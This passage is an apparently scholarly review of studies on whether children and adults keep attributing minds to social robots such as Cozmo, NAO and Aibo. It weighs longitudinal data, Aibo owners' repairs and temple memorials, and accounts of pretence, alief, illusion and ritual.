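The three-phase model predicts that the average for the whole group will rise, fall and level off, as it did here, but the timing fits less well. In the model, getting used to a robot takes up to several days, whereas the children's average had not fallen at all after two weeks. Most of the fall came in the next two weeks. The researchers questioned the children too seldom to find the exact peak, but if the model is right about the phases, they probably last longer for a toy that children play with at home when they feel like it.

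The two groups could also fit the three-factor theory if some children wanted company and others only wanted to understand the robot. Kühne and colleagues tested this by choosing a stand-in for each factor and checking whether it predicted a child's group.

The researchers relied on parents' reports to measure both needs. They measured the need for company by a child's problems with other children, such as having nobody to play with, and the need to predict by a kind of curiosity driven by discomfort at not understanding something. Neither measure predicted the path a child followed (p = .55 and p = .54), and neither did the child's age or sex. This is only weak evidence against the theory. As the researchers point out, a child without friends at school may have close brothers and sisters. Parents also reported few problems with other children, with an average of 2.06 out of 5, so the sample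 may not have included many lonely children.

When Kühne and colleagues looked separately at how much mind the children first saw in Cozmo and how much that changed, curiosity made no difference to either. This counts against a possible explanation of the curiosity result that would save the theory. Curious children might begin by seeing more mind in the robot and then lose the impression faster as they figure it out, so that they don't belong clearly to either group. It would be better to ask the children each time how well they could predict the robot, because the theory is about a need that shrinks with experience, not a lasting trait.

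The stand-in for the first factor, knowledge, did predict the path. Children who had more often seen real robots on television, online, or in books and magazines were more likely to belong to the larger group. Each extra point on a five-point scale of exposure multiplied their odds by 1.72. Kühne and colleagues had expected this result because news reports tend to dwell on how advanced robots are. The children had probably learned from the media what impressive robots can do, but little about how they work. Knowing how robots work should reduce the need to compare them with humans, but the study did not measure that knowledge.

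### Opposite changes within one score

Van den Berghe and colleagues found that children came to see a different kind of mind in a robot, although the overall score hardly changed. Their questions were more detailed than the Cozmo questionnaire, which gave only a single score and so could not show such a change. The 104 Dutch kindergartners in their study, on average 5 years and 8 months old, had seven English lessons of about 17 minutes each over about three weeks with a NAO, a small humanoid robot that the researchers called Robin. Before and after the lessons, the children answered twelve yes-or-no questions about what Robin could do or feel.

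On average, the children said yes to 60% of the questions before the lessons and 57% afterwards, which is not a significant difference, but their answers to some individual questions changed substantially. The share who thought Robin could recognise them rose from 49% to 89%, and the share who thought it understood them rose from 66% to 74%. Belief that Robin could be sad fell from 66% to 41%, and belief that it could feel pain fell from 46% to 29%. Fewer children thought that it could feel being tickled or needed to eat.

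Yes answers to the eleven questions other than the one about recognition fell from about 61% to 55%. Yes answers to the recognition question rose, which offset more than half of that decline in the overall total.

Van den Berghe and colleagues describe a shift towards seeing Robin as a mechanical being with mental abilities and positive feelings. Most of the answers fit this description, including those of the 92% who thought both times that Robin could enjoy something, but the share who thought that Robin could think fell from 78% to 65%. The answers don't follow a simple pattern of more agency and less experience.

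The children's reasons suggest a simpler explanation, that they had learned what this particular robot did. Robin used each child's name and referred to earlier lessons, and children who had at first said that it had not yet met them later explained that it said their name every time. Its eyes changed colour when it was supposed to be happy, but it never displayed sadness. It was therefore reasonable for the children to become surer that Robin recognised people and less sure that it could be sad. A robot programmed to display sadness might have made them surer that it could be sad. The children were not just gaining or losing a general belief in the robot's mind.

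Here too, most children's answers changed even though the average stayed flat. Forty-five children changed their number of yes answers by at most one, while 35 gave fewer the second time and 24 gave more. The researchers acknowledge that some of this movement is probably chance, because children who happen to score unusually high or low the first time tend to score closer to the average the next. Attributions fell more among boys and younger children, whereas Kühne and colleagues found no such differences in their narrower age range.

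The children were first questioned after a group session in which they had danced with Robin, shaken its hand and heard how it resembled people and differed from them. Van den Berghe and colleagues' study therefore has no measurement from before contact, and its first measurement corresponds to the second Cozmo measurement. When the studies are compared from that point, both show that average attribution hardly changes in the first two or three weeks after children meet a robot. Van den Berghe and colleagues' study ended about when the Cozmo ratings began to fall, so it cannot show whether attribution persists.

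A smaller study found an even sharper contrast between measures. In *Reading socially*, Michaelis and Mutlu (2018) gave 12 children aged 10 to 12 a robot called Minnie to read with at home for two weeks, and interviewed them after they had met it and again at the end. Kühne and colleagues report that the number of children who ascribed emotions and a personality to Minnie rose from two to nine, and the number who called it a companion rose from seven to ten. They also report that the number who described it in human terms fell from eleven to six, and the number who called it aware or alive fell from twelve to eight.

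Children attributed more emotion to the robot Minnie as they became familiar with it, but less awareness, so a study that measured only one of these would have given a misleading answer about whether mind attribution deepens or fades. The two changes are compatible. After two weeks, a child may know Minnie's manner well enough to call it shy or cheerful, as a reader might describe a character in a novel, and also be surer than before that it is not alive.

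The numbers are too small to support much more than this. All 12 children called Minnie aware or alive at the first interview, so that count could only stay the same or fall. The count for emotions and personality began at two, so it had more room to rise than to fall. Ordinary inconsistency in children's answers would push the two counts in the directions observed even if the children's beliefs hadn't changed. The larger language-learning study is better evidence because its answers moved in different directions from starting points in the middle. For example, belief that Robin could feel pain began at 46%, and belief that it could recognise the child began at 49%.

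Van den Berghe and colleagues cite an older study with similar results. Bernstein and Crowley (2008) asked children between four and seven whether various things, including two robots, were alive and intelligent. Children with more experience of robots were less likely to say a robot was alive, but more likely to say it had a kind of intelligence unique to robots. Because the study compared different children rather than following the same ones over time, an existing interest in machines might explain both their experience and their answers.

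A University of Wisconsin–Madison article, *kids connect with robot reading partners*, describes two weeks with Minnie as "an eternity for a robot interaction". That is fair by the standards of the field, but the Cozmo children's average was highest after two weeks. If Kühne and colleagues had stopped then, they would have found a rise and no decline.

### Closeness and the sense of company

To measure attachment, Ligthart and colleagues also asked the children how close they felt to Hero, using questions about friendship, after the first, third and fifth sessions. Closeness stayed about the same up to the third session, then fell by more than half a point on the five-point scale in both groups. It ended at 3.95 among the children Hero remembered and 3.41 among the rest. The first group came to feel less close to Hero but remained just as willing to talk to it.

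Social penetration theory predicts the opposite, a bond that grows slowly as the child confides more. The children did not confide more either. The researchers counted the words in their answers to three open questions per session and found no significant change. This is a rather unfair test of the theory, because the robot gave the children little reason to confide in it. The researchers avoided sensitive subjects to protect the children's privacy, so one of the questions might be why chili pepper was the child's favourite pizza topping.

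Ligthart and colleagues offer another explanation for the fall in closeness. In the first session, the children may have rated the friendship they imagined having with a robot, and in the last session, the friendship they had actually had. The scores could then have fallen without the friendship getting worse. Answers to questions about robots' minds could shift in the same way. A child who has just met a talking robot may base her answers on robots she has seen in films, but after eight weeks she may base them on the robot in her bedroom.

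The newest study of these questions, *Robots as social companions?* (Sharan, Peter and colleagues, 2025), tested whether one response to a robot strengthens another. It analysed five rounds of answers from 400 children aged 8 to 9, almost certainly the same children as in the Cozmo project, since Kühne and colleagues report the same number of participants and rounds. It measured how far the children saw the robot as a companion and how strongly they felt its social presence, roughly the sense of being with another social being. If companionship builds up an impression of a mind, children who see the robot more as a companion in one round should feel its presence more strongly in the next.

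In a first analysis, companionship led to a stronger sense of social presence about half of the time, while presence generally did not lead to companionship. But some children may rate everything about the robot highly in every round, which would make the two measures correlate even if neither affected the other. A second analysis separated these lasting differences between children from changes within each child, and it showed no consistent relation over time. On this evidence, a child who grows fonder of a robot's company does not regularly go on to feel more strongly that somebody is there. Social presence is a feeling, though, so the result does not show whether the children's beliefs changed.

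An experiment by van Straten and colleagues (2020), described by van den Berghe and colleagues, separates closeness from mind attribution more directly. The researchers told some children that a robot lacked psychological abilities such as self-consciousness. These children ascribed fewer human qualities to the robot and trusted it less, but they may have felt no less close to it. The drop in mind attribution agrees with Weizenbaum's remark that explaining a program dispels its magic. The children's closeness to the robot seems to have depended on something other than believing it had these abilities.

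### Adults and androids

Almost all of this evidence comes from children, who may be more willing than adults to see a mind in a robot and who are still learning what kinds of thing have one. In *Persistence of the Uncanny Valley*, Zlotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015) measured adults' responses repeatedly, but over about an hour rather than weeks. They wanted to know whether people get used to androids that look almost human, which many find eerie. In the uncanny valley theory, people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, but feel uneasy when the likeness is almost perfect.

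The researchers analysed answers from 58 Japanese undergraduates, each of whom talked three times to one of two robots. One was Geminoid HI-2, an android built as a copy of a real person, and the other was Robovie R2, a more mechanical robot with a head and hands. A hidden operator controlled the robot's responses. The first conversation was small talk about things like the weather. In the second and third, the robot interviewed the student for a job. It nodded and made approving sounds with half of the students, and gave discouraging signals, such as shaking its head, with the rest.

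Average eeriness fell from 3.25 on a five-point scale after the first conversation to 3.11 after the third. The drop was small, and the direct comparison between the two was not quite significant (p = .08). A second test, which measured how quickly the students associated the robot with words such as "freaky", showed no change. The students may therefore have become a little less uneasy about both robots, but they found the android eerier than the mechanical robot throughout.

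Two other scales are closer to mind attribution. The human nature scale covers qualities thought to distinguish people from automata, such as warmth and basic emotions, and Zlotowski and colleagues treat it as corresponding to experience. The human uniqueness scale covers qualities thought to distinguish people from animals, such as intelligence, and they treat it as corresponding to agency. The students' ratings of the robots' human nature fell from 3.40 out of 7 after the first conversation to 2.88 after the second and 2.86 after the third. Their ratings of human uniqueness did not change significantly, but little can be concluded from this because the answers on that scale were so inconsistent with one another (an alpha as low as 0.54).

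Changes in the task and the robots' behavior are a more likely explanation for the fall in human nature ratings than fading novelty. The whole drop came between the first and second conversations, when friendly small talk gave way to a job interview and half of the robots became discouraging. Students who met a discouraging robot rated its human nature lower from then on. Ratings held steady between the second and third conversations, when the task didn't change. If repetition alone had caused the drop, they should have kept falling.

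The result still indicates that people can become more comfortable with a humanlike machine without crediting it with more feeling. Ratings of eeriness and human nature both fell within the hour, but the two were almost unrelated across the students (a correlation of 0.13). Ratings of human nature were more closely related to liking (a correlation of 0.54), and the students rated the mechanical Robovie higher on human nature than the android that looked like a man.

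## Aibo owners over two decades

The six-month trial of 70 robots in people's homes was long for the field, but some people have lived for many years with Aibo, a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999. Some of the robots have outlived their owners. Researchers and journalists have recorded these owners' experience through forum postings, interviews and an ethnography, but not through repeated questionnaires. Such sources can show that particular owners stayed attached to their robots, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happened or what the owners thought the robot was.

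### The robot and its repairers

The first 3,000 Aibos for the Japanese market sold out in 20 minutes at 250,000 yen each, then more than $2,000 (Suzuki, 2015, *In Japan, robot dogs are for life*). Sony eventually sold about 150,000 in several versions. It ended production in 2006 but kept a repair clinic open until March 2014. By then it had run out of spare parts, according to Satō's *Remembering AIBO* (2016).

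Owners whose robots broke after that could turn to A-Fun, a repair company that the former Sony engineer Nobuyuki Norimatsu had founded in 2011. Its technicians had never worked on an Aibo and had neither plans nor parts, so the first repair took four months. News of it spread, and by February 2015 more than 180 robots were on the waiting list. Satō reports 400 completed repairs. A-Fun could get parts only from other Aibos, which it first bought at online auctions and later received as donations from owners. In January 2015 it began holding memorial services for the donated robots at Kōfuku-ji, a Buddhist temple in Chiba Prefecture, before taking them apart.

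Sony released a new model, spelled "aibo" in lower case, in January 2018. By late 2026 it had been out for more than eight years, longer than Sony made the original, and the newest of the original robots were about 20 years old.

The original Aibo could walk, sit, stretch, kick a ball and dance. It had a camera, a microphone and other sensors, and the last version could talk. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, Sony advertised six emotions for that version: happiness, anger, fear, sadness, surprise and discontent.

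Each robot also changed with use. It started with a library of behaviours, and its owner's reactions changed how often it performed each one. A sharp tap on the head after an action made the robot less likely to repeat it, and a stroke under the chin made it more likely to (Los Angeles Times, 2001). Sony's engineers added four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood (White and Katsuno, *Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, 2021). Sony promised similar changes in the 2018 model. Fortune (2018) reported that the new robots were identical out of the box but could differ from one another, and from how they had behaved earlier, within weeks or months.

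When an owner said that her Aibo had its own personality, she was partly reporting a fact about its behaviour, whatever she thought caused it. Gary Wilkes, who belonged to an Aibo club in Los Angeles, told the Los Angeles Times that he could usually pick out his own robot from a roomful, though he admitted he might be fooling himself.

If people attribute minds to machines because they need to predict them, that belief should decline as a machine becomes familiar. Aibo's design should delay the decline, because the robot kept changing and did not reliably obey. White and Katsuno recount that its engineers rewrote Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics so that the robot would sometimes answer its owner with "nasty things". Norimatsu thinks owners grew fond of Aibo because it was disobedient at first and adjusted to them over the years, much as a child might.

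According to *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, Aibo's designers made it react at once to a loud sound but pause before responding to certain other things, as if it were deliberating. They also made it look plainly mechanical to lower people's expectations, so that its lifelike movements would have more effect.

Owners are hard to compare because Aibo's learning system made the robot more active with constant play and more sedentary with neglect. An owner who lost interest would have ended up with a duller robot, which gave her less reason to return to it. Two people who were equally keen in the first month could have differed widely in their interest by the second year, partly because their robots had come to behave differently.

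### What owners wrote online

The best-known figures on how owners spoke about Aibo come from *Hardware companions?* (2003), for which Friedman, Kahn and Hagman analysed 6,438 spontaneous postings. The postings came from three online forums for owners of robotic pets, according to the University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002).

The researchers sorted the remarks by how they portrayed Aibo. Of the members, 75% spoke of it as a piece of technology and 49% as life-like. 60% spoke of its mental states, and 59% of social rapport with it. Members seldom gave Aibo moral standing, for example by writing that it deserved respect, had rights or was responsible for its actions.

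At least 35% of members both spoke of Aibo as technology and ascribed mental states to it, since 60% ascribed mental states and only 25% did not speak of it as technology. The overlap between technological and life-like essences was probably larger still. In a shorter report on the forums, Kahn, Friedman and Hagman gave a figure of 79% for essences in general. If this counts everyone who mentioned either kind of essence, then 75 + 49 − 79 = 45% of members mentioned both, and only 4% described Aibo as somehow alive without also describing it as a machine.

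In *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, Hsu appears to reverse the meaning of the first figure, writing that 75% of owners considered Aibo more than a machine. Hsu also cites a 2004 paper by the research group behind the original figure, in which 38% of owners said that Aibo had feelings. This is well below the 60% for mental states in general, so a sizeable minority of those who ascribed some mental state to the robot apparently did not think it had feelings.

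Fewer than 10% of the owners wrote that their robot had rights or could be blamed, according to The Christian Science Monitor. This low figure for moral standing is hard to interpret, because owners who didn't mention the subject may still have believed their robot had it. People on a forum for owners of living dogs may also go for months without mentioning the rights of dogs, and the study had no such forum for comparison.

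Genie Boutchia of Plymouth, Massachusetts, told The Christian Science Monitor that she felt guilty when she played less with her Aibo, Lila, than with two newer models, and that she had refused an $850 offer for Lila. She said she knew the robots had no feelings, but that owners "do imbue them with personality over time". Her protectiveness seems to have grown with familiarity without changing her belief that the robots had no feelings.

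The forum percentages can't show whether such a pattern was common. They combine each member's early and late posts, so someone who called Aibo sad in the first week and never again could count the same as someone who did so for a year. Members who wrote more also had more chances to fall into every category. The University of Washington described the study as complete in May 2002, less than three years after Sony delivered the first robots, so no member could have owned one for longer than that. People who join a forum about a robot dog are also likely to be enthusiasts, and owners who had stopped using theirs had little reason to post.

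### Repair and letting go

In *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, Kamino, Šabanović and Jung use interviews from 2023 to study how owners and companies deal with robots that wear out. They interviewed representatives of A-Fun and of two companies that make other social robots, Sharp and Groove X. Sharp makes RoBoHoN, a small humanoid that also works as a phone, and Groove X makes Lovot, a soft, warm robot on wheels.

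They also interviewed 13 owners in the Tokyo area, ten women and three men aged 31 to 76, for up to an hour each. Eight had the new aibo, and two of those eight also had a RoBoHoN. Four had a Lovot, and one had only RoBoHoNs. The interviewees had owned their robots for between 4 and 64 months. None was interviewed as an owner of the original Aibo, so the study's information about those owners comes from Norimatsu and his colleague Emiko Norimatsu.

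When Kamino and colleagues asked owners how they imagined the relationship ending, some said they feared losing the robot. One said that an aibo that no longer woke up would feel similar to losing a pet. Another had chosen a robot over a living dog to avoid that grief, but now dreaded the day Sony would stop supporting it. Several were stocking up on parts. Most of the owners, many of whom were older, worried more about what would happen to the robot after their own deaths, and three friends had promised to look after one another's aibos.

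A RoBoHoN owner said that after living with the robot for long enough, one becomes attached and no longer feels that it is just an object, though she did not say what else it had become. She also refused to erase its memory while she was alive because the memory held their shared history, a reason that would apply equally to a diary or a photo album.

One couple had inherited an aibo from the husband's mother. It had stayed with her in hospital when people could not visit, and the couple kept up her habit of playing with it at the same time every day. But the robot mistook the son for his mother and kept approaching him as though it were looking for her. He found this so painful to watch that he and his wife reset its memory. His wife worried about who would care for the robot when she was gone, then laughed and said she switched it on and off whenever it suited her. The couple were clearly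 very attached to the robot, but neither the reset nor her use of the off switch suggests that they thought it could be harmed.

A-Fun's accounts point to similar feelings among owners of the original Aibo. A repair can cost up to $700, takes at least two weeks and may fail. Emiko Norimatsu said technicians have to be careful with scratches, because owners see them as proof of a shared life and say the robot would be a different one without them. Hideko Mori, who was 70 when Suzuki wrote about her, had owned her Aibo for around eight years when it stopped walking. She e-mailed a former Sony worker in the robot's name, asking whether it had to die. After a two-month repair, she was delighted to have it home in good health.

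More recently, A-Fun has received a growing number of requests from owners' children and other relatives. One customer had an Aibo repaired for a 90-year-old mother who was moving into a care facility. Sony ended production in 2006, so an owner whose Aibo still mattered to her in 2023 had probably had it for at least 17 years, though some people may have bought theirs second-hand. Even a few such owners refute the claim that attachment to a robot always wears off with its novelty.

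But some of the language that makes these owners sound like believers comes from the companies. A-Fun calls the donated robots organ donors, and Emiko Norimatsu said the company chose the word "donation" so customers would not feel they were throwing their robots away. Both A-Fun and Sony place used robots with "foster" owners. While an aibo is in for repair, Sony's app shows it with an ice pack on its head. An owner who says her robot is in hospital may only be using the name of the service she paid for. Still, one RoBoHoN owner said she was happy when Sharp's staff treated her robot as a living thing, so at least some customers welcome these words.

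Unpredictable behaviour may help owners keep seeing a mind in a robot after the first months. Miyazawa and Yoshie (2026), in *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo*, interviewed five people who had owned the new aibo for more than a year. When the robot wandered off suddenly or paused as if thinking, the owners took this as a sign of individuality, and it strengthened their bond. They also read sadness into its behaviour after a scolding. This fits the theory that people see more mind in what they cannot predict. But the researchers recruited these owners through social media communities and personal contacts, which probably left out owners who found the same pauses tedious.

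### What happens at a memorial

White and Katsuno studied the Aibo memorials as part of fieldwork with robot engineers, marketers and Buddhist priests. White attended the April 2018 memorial. The robots sat side by side on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, facing the priest, Bungen Ōi, and about fifty people. Each wore a tag with its family's name and home town, and A-Fun's staff had propped up the heads so the robots looked straight ahead. At some services Ōi has laid out pliers, wire clippers and circuit testers as offerings, because he thought they might suit robots better than fruit and flowers.

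Ōi began by chanting from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the robots' spirits. He then walked along the row waving prayer beads to free the spirits from the mechanical bodies, and read a prayer dedicating the merit of the service to them. After he spoke informally about life and the Buddha-nature, a small humanoid robot named Palro recited the closing sutra with two doglike assistants. A-Fun's employees then boxed the robots and sent them to the service centre for dismantling.

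The organisers' explanations of the ceremony do not support the idea that everyone present believed the robots had minds. Ōi told Satō that Aibo is a machine without feelings and acts as a mirror for human emotions. He has also said that all things have a bit of soul, according to WBGO's *In Japan, Old Robot Dogs Get A Buddhist Send-Off*. The two remarks are compatible if having a soul in his sense does not require thinking or feeling. Japanese temples have long held services for worn-out sewing needles and for dolls, which make it easier for owners to part with them.

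Norimatsu's view depends more on the owners' feelings. He told Suzuki he believes they feel their robots have souls for as long as the robots are with them. He has explained that the service is meant to return the souls to the owners and turn each robot back into a machine, whose parts A-Fun can then use.

The owners' words survive mainly in letters they sent with the robots. One owner was relieved that someone would pray for her Aibo. Another wrote of crying over the decision to say goodbye and asked A-Fun to help other Aibos. These letters express grief and perhaps a feeling that the robot was a companion, but neither writer mentions believing or doubting that it had a mind.

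White and Katsuno argue that people at the memorials cultivate a kind of amusement, an openness to treating robots as alive that includes play and enchantment. In their account, people do this while remembering the difference between the artificial and the living. Ōi, for example, told Suzuki that the mismatch between advanced technology and a very old rite thrilled him. Sony's engineers had programmed four stages of life, and users added death as a fifth when the robots broke down.

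White and Katsuno regard the capacity to sense life in a robot as something people can exercise. They reject the views that it comes simply from an ancient Japanese belief in spirits and that engineers can produce it by modelling universal features of life. If they are right, the sense of life could deepen with practice, at least among people who take part in such ceremonies and owners' gatherings. But a single temple ceremony cannot show how that sense changed in any one owner. A-Fun's employees also outnumbered the owners, so fewer than about 25 of the fifty or so people present can have been owners.

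Culture probably still affects how owners mourn. The roboticist Karl MacDorman told Hsu that Shinto, which attributes souls to stones and other inanimate objects, helps to explain why some Japanese owners want a funeral. Yet Hsu writes that American soldiers have also held funerals for bomb-disposal robots, one reportedly with a 21-gun salute. Those robots looked like tracked vehicles with arms, and nobody had designed them to seem alive. The soldiers had relied on them in danger, which can create a strong attachment in much less time than Aibo owners had spent with their robots.

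### What share of owners the memorials represent

News reports about the memorials can give the impression that Aibo owners in general stayed devoted. The April 2018 service included 114 robots, according to WBGO, although White and Katsuno count 109. The larger number gives

114 ÷ 150,000 = 0.00076,

or 0.076% of all the Aibos sold, about one in 1,300. The cumulative count is a better measure. Burch (2018), in *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*, and WBGO both put the total up to and including that service at about 800, which is 0.53% of sales, or roughly one robot in 190.

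No later total is as well documented, but Emiko Norimatsu told Kamino and colleagues that A-Fun arranges funerals for 60 to 70 Aibos a year. Even 70 a year from April 2018 to late 2026 would add only about 600, bringing the total to 1,400, or 0.93% of the 150,000 sold. The sales figure also includes robots sold abroad, whose owners were unlikely to send them to a temple near Tokyo. If only half of the 150,000 were sold in Japan, the 800 robots would be about 1.1% of those.

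The number of robots on the altar is compatible with almost any rate of lasting attachment, so it doesn't show that the other 99% of owners stopped caring either. If only 1% of buyers formed a lasting bond and everyone else was bored within a month, there would still be about 1,500 devoted owners, enough to fill every memorial so far. If half of all buyers stayed attached for life, the memorials might look exactly the same, because A-Fun already can't meet the demand for funerals.

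This is severe survivorship bias, because a researcher or reporter at a memorial could notice only owners who had paid a high price for a robot dog, kept it for years, heard of A-Fun and decided to give the robot up. Bored owners dropped out early and left almost no record. Some attached owners dropped out too. Emiko Norimatsu said that many owners disposed of broken Aibos between Sony's 2006 announcement and the start of A-Fun's repairs, apparently because they thought a robot that no one could repair was dead.

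An owner's absence from the memorials is especially weak evidence that attachment has ended, because A-Fun dismantles the robots soon after the service. People whose Aibo still works have no reason to send it. Others display an Aibo at home after it stops moving, and the most attached owners may be the least willing to let anyone take theirs apart.

A robot's presence at a service is ambiguous as well. Hsu writes that the owners of the robots at the January 2015 service had died, and A-Fun now receives Aibos from people who feel guilty about throwing out a dead parent's robot. Such a donation shows that the parent cherished the robot, or that the child thinks so, but it is weak evidence that either of them ever saw a mind in it.

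None of these studies measured how much mind the same Aibo owners attributed to their robots at different times. Friedman and colleagues pooled the forum postings, Kamino and colleagues asked mainly about endings, and Miyazawa and Yoshie interviewed each owner once and recommend longitudinal designs for future work. Some people have owned an Aibo for eight years or more, but no study questioned them before they first met one or recorded how much mind they saw in it when they unpacked it. The Cozmo study has a starting measurement but ends after eight weeks.

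## Whether lasting talk of a mind expresses belief

Without such measurements, the case for lasting belief rests mainly on how long-term owners talk. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some owners speak of their machine's feelings for years.
2. People who speak of a machine's feelings believe that it has them.
3. Therefore, some owners believe for years that their machine has feelings.

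The first premise is fairly safe. Hideko Mori, for example, had owned her Aibo for about eight years when she asked in its name whether it had to die. The second premise is harder to defend. People usually mean what they say, and when a neighbour says that her dog is frightened, we take her literally. But people also say, without meaning it, that a printer hates them. The premise also has to hold for the whole period. An owner may believe that her robot is sad when she says so in the first month, but say it in the fifth year only out of habit, after she has stopped believing it.

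Suppose an owner tells visitors that her robot dog gets lonely while she is out, and switches it off every night. She could mean this literally and still switch it off, since she may think of that as putting the dog to sleep. Leaving it running alone all day would be harder to reconcile with literal belief, because she could spare it the loneliness by switching it off. If she believes the dog gets lonely, she should also say yes when asked whether it really feels lonely, spend money to prevent it, and think that neglect wrongs the robot. Her belief should weaken if an engineer shows her that the robot whines whenever its camera has detected no face for ten minutes.

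There are at least four other ways to understand this owner, and in each she could keep talking about loneliness without believing in it.

### Pretence

A child who asks a hand puppet how it slept does not think that puppets sleep. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people treat robots in much the same way, which would explain why they chat with robots they know are machines.

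Their account starts from ordinary depictions. Someone pointing at Michelangelo's *David* can say that it is marble, that it is a statue, or that it is David about to fight Goliath. An Aibo can likewise be described as a machine with a battery, a model of a dog, or the dog that the model represents. Owners play with the dog while staying aware of the machine, and they know that the dog stops when they press the switch on the back of its neck. On this reading, the owner in the example is pretending that there is a dog and that it is lonely. Just as a reader can close a sad novel at bedtime, the owner can switch off the machine at night without contradicting the pretence.

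People can step in and out of such a pretence within seconds. When a serving robot said "Cheers!" to a Danish woman, she lifted her glass and answered in English. Then she tilted her head towards her friends and spoke to them in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a human waiter. Other people decline to join in. In an experiment where participants guided an Aibo along a route, the robot began by asking how they were. One participant answered and returned the question, while another paused for two seconds and told it to go straight. The two may have believed the same thing about what the robot was and differed only in their willingness to play along.

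Pretence can also produce strong feelings. Clark and Fischer cite a study in which 150 students watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, where a mother grieves for her daughter. About 20% cried, presumably without believing that the actress had lost a child.

Clark and Fischer use the same idea to explain puzzling answers that Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) collected from 90 people aged 9 to 15 who had spent 15 minutes with the robot Robovie. 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. Clark and Fischer think "Robovie" can mean either the character, who has feelings, or the machine, which a person can sell. But the participants could have meant both answers literally, since dogs have feelings and people sell dogs. Clark and Fischer anticipate this objection and reply that Robovie spoke fluent English in a man's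 voice, and nobody can sell a man. Yet 38% of the participants would not call Robovie either living or not living, so many of them probably did not think of it as a man.

In *The now and future of social robots as depictions*, one of the commentaries published alongside the article, Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that the article makes two claims, that robots are depictions and that people conceive of them as depictions. Only the second claim concerns owners' beliefs, and it could be false even if the first is true. For example, a visitor who mistakes a waxwork guard for a real one and asks it for directions is not pretending, even though the waxwork is a depiction.

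Caruana and Cross raise a similar problem in their commentary. A puppet's strings or its puppeteer remind people that someone is operating it, but a robot's controls are out of sight. In many experiments, a hidden operator controls the robot while the participants believe it is acting by itself. This doesn't mean they believe the robot feels, but they have at least one false belief about it where the account would predict pretence.

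Blatter and Weber-Guskar object that feelings about fiction rarely lead to action; people frightened by a film, for example, stay in their seats. Clark and Fischer supposed that someone who saw a forklift hit the robot Asimo would not rush to help it, though she would rush to help a person. Blatter and Weber-Guskar call this a conjecture and cite reports of soldiers who risked their lives to save their robots.

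In their reply, Clark and Fischer say that emotions about fictional scenes are real and sometimes lead to action. Clark occasionally shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films. However, shouting at a television puts him in no danger, so it does little to explain why a soldier would run into danger. In another commentary, Eng, Chi and Gray argued that people see robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer reply that seeing something "as" a real agent implies that it only looks like one. That may be right about the robot, but it leaves open what people think, since they could be sincerely mistaken, like the visitor to the waxworks who is wrong about the guard.

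Clark and Fischer have therefore explained how people could talk about a robot's feelings for years without believing in them, but they have not shown that most owners do so. They say that people immersed in a depiction can stay immersed without renewed effort until something interrupts them, such as the robot freezing. Bhatti and Robert, by contrast, cite studies in which people found it tiring to keep treating robots as humanlike. If Clark and Fischer are right, the owner of a reliable robot could keep up the pretence indefinitely without ever believing that the robot has a mind.

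### Alief

The owner may be reacting automatically rather than playing. She may know that nobody is waiting at home and still feel uneasy when the robot whines, or feel a pang as she presses the switch. The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the word "alief" in 2008 for an automatic response of this kind, which can conflict with what a person believes. One of her examples is a visitor who steps onto a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. He believes the glass will hold him, but the drop frightens him and makes him want to step back. More evidence of the glass's strength would not help much, because he already accepts that it is safe.

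Unlike pretence, alief is involuntary. Blatter and Weber-Guskar defend the depiction account by suggesting something close to alief. People may distinguish the machine from the character in their thinking but not in their feelings, especially when the robot is in the room. Genie Boutchia, who felt guilty about neglecting her Aibo while saying it had no feelings, fits this description well.

For *Sexuality and Affection in the Time of Technological Innovation*, Aoki and Kimura (2021) surveyed RoBoHoN owners through a Facebook group with 656 members and received answers from 39. One owner knew that the robot was not alive but said it would feel alive to them if it broke.

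If experience shapes an alief more than argument does, years of ownership could weaken or strengthen it. An owner who ignores the robot's whining every evening may stop reacting to it. Another who comforts the robot each time is practising her response, so her unease could grow while her opinion of the robot stays the same. An observer might easily mistake her growing unease for deepening belief.

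Researchers can also easily mistake a hidden belief for alief. An owner who believes that her robot is lonely, but is too embarrassed to admit it, would deny the belief and rush home, just as an owner with alief would. A researcher could tell the two apart by varying how much time owners have to think. Alief should influence quick reactions more than considered decisions, whereas a hidden belief should influence both.

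### A stubborn illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. In the same way, the owner's robot might look lonely to her when it sits by the door, even if she doesn't believe it is. Such an appearance differs from alief because it need not come with any emotion or urge. She could notice that the robot looks lonely without feeling sad or wanting to comfort it.

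The neuroscientist Anil Seth has applied this comparison to AI, arguing that a system may keep seeming conscious to people who are convinced it is not. The philosopher Jonathan Birch describes a related illusion, in which chatbot users have the impression of talking to a single partner throughout a conversation, although different machines may compute the replies. A user could know this and still have that impression.

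Some RoBoHoN owners answered as one would expect of people under such an illusion. When Aoki and Kimura asked whether the robot had a heart or soul, nine of the 39 replied that it looked alive. That answer describes how the robot appears, and an owner can give it without believing that the robot has a heart or soul.

The comparison with a visual illusion is imperfect, however, because the lines on the page never change, while a machine's replies can break the illusion, as ELIZA's soon do. An illusion of mind might therefore persist after people learn how the machine works, but not after a run of bad replies. It should last as long as the machine's behaviour stays convincing.

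### Ritual

Talking about a machine's feelings can also be part of treating objects properly. The owner may greet her robot when she comes home, say that it must have been lonely, and wish it good night before switching it off. Japanese temples hold services for worn-out needles, and someone who thanks a needle there need not believe that it could feel.

Aoki and Kimura argue that Japan's spiritual and cultural history helps explain affection for artificial companions. They describe, for example, ancient clay figures that served as substitutes for human sacrifices in funeral rites. A figure can stand in for a person this way without anyone believing it is conscious.

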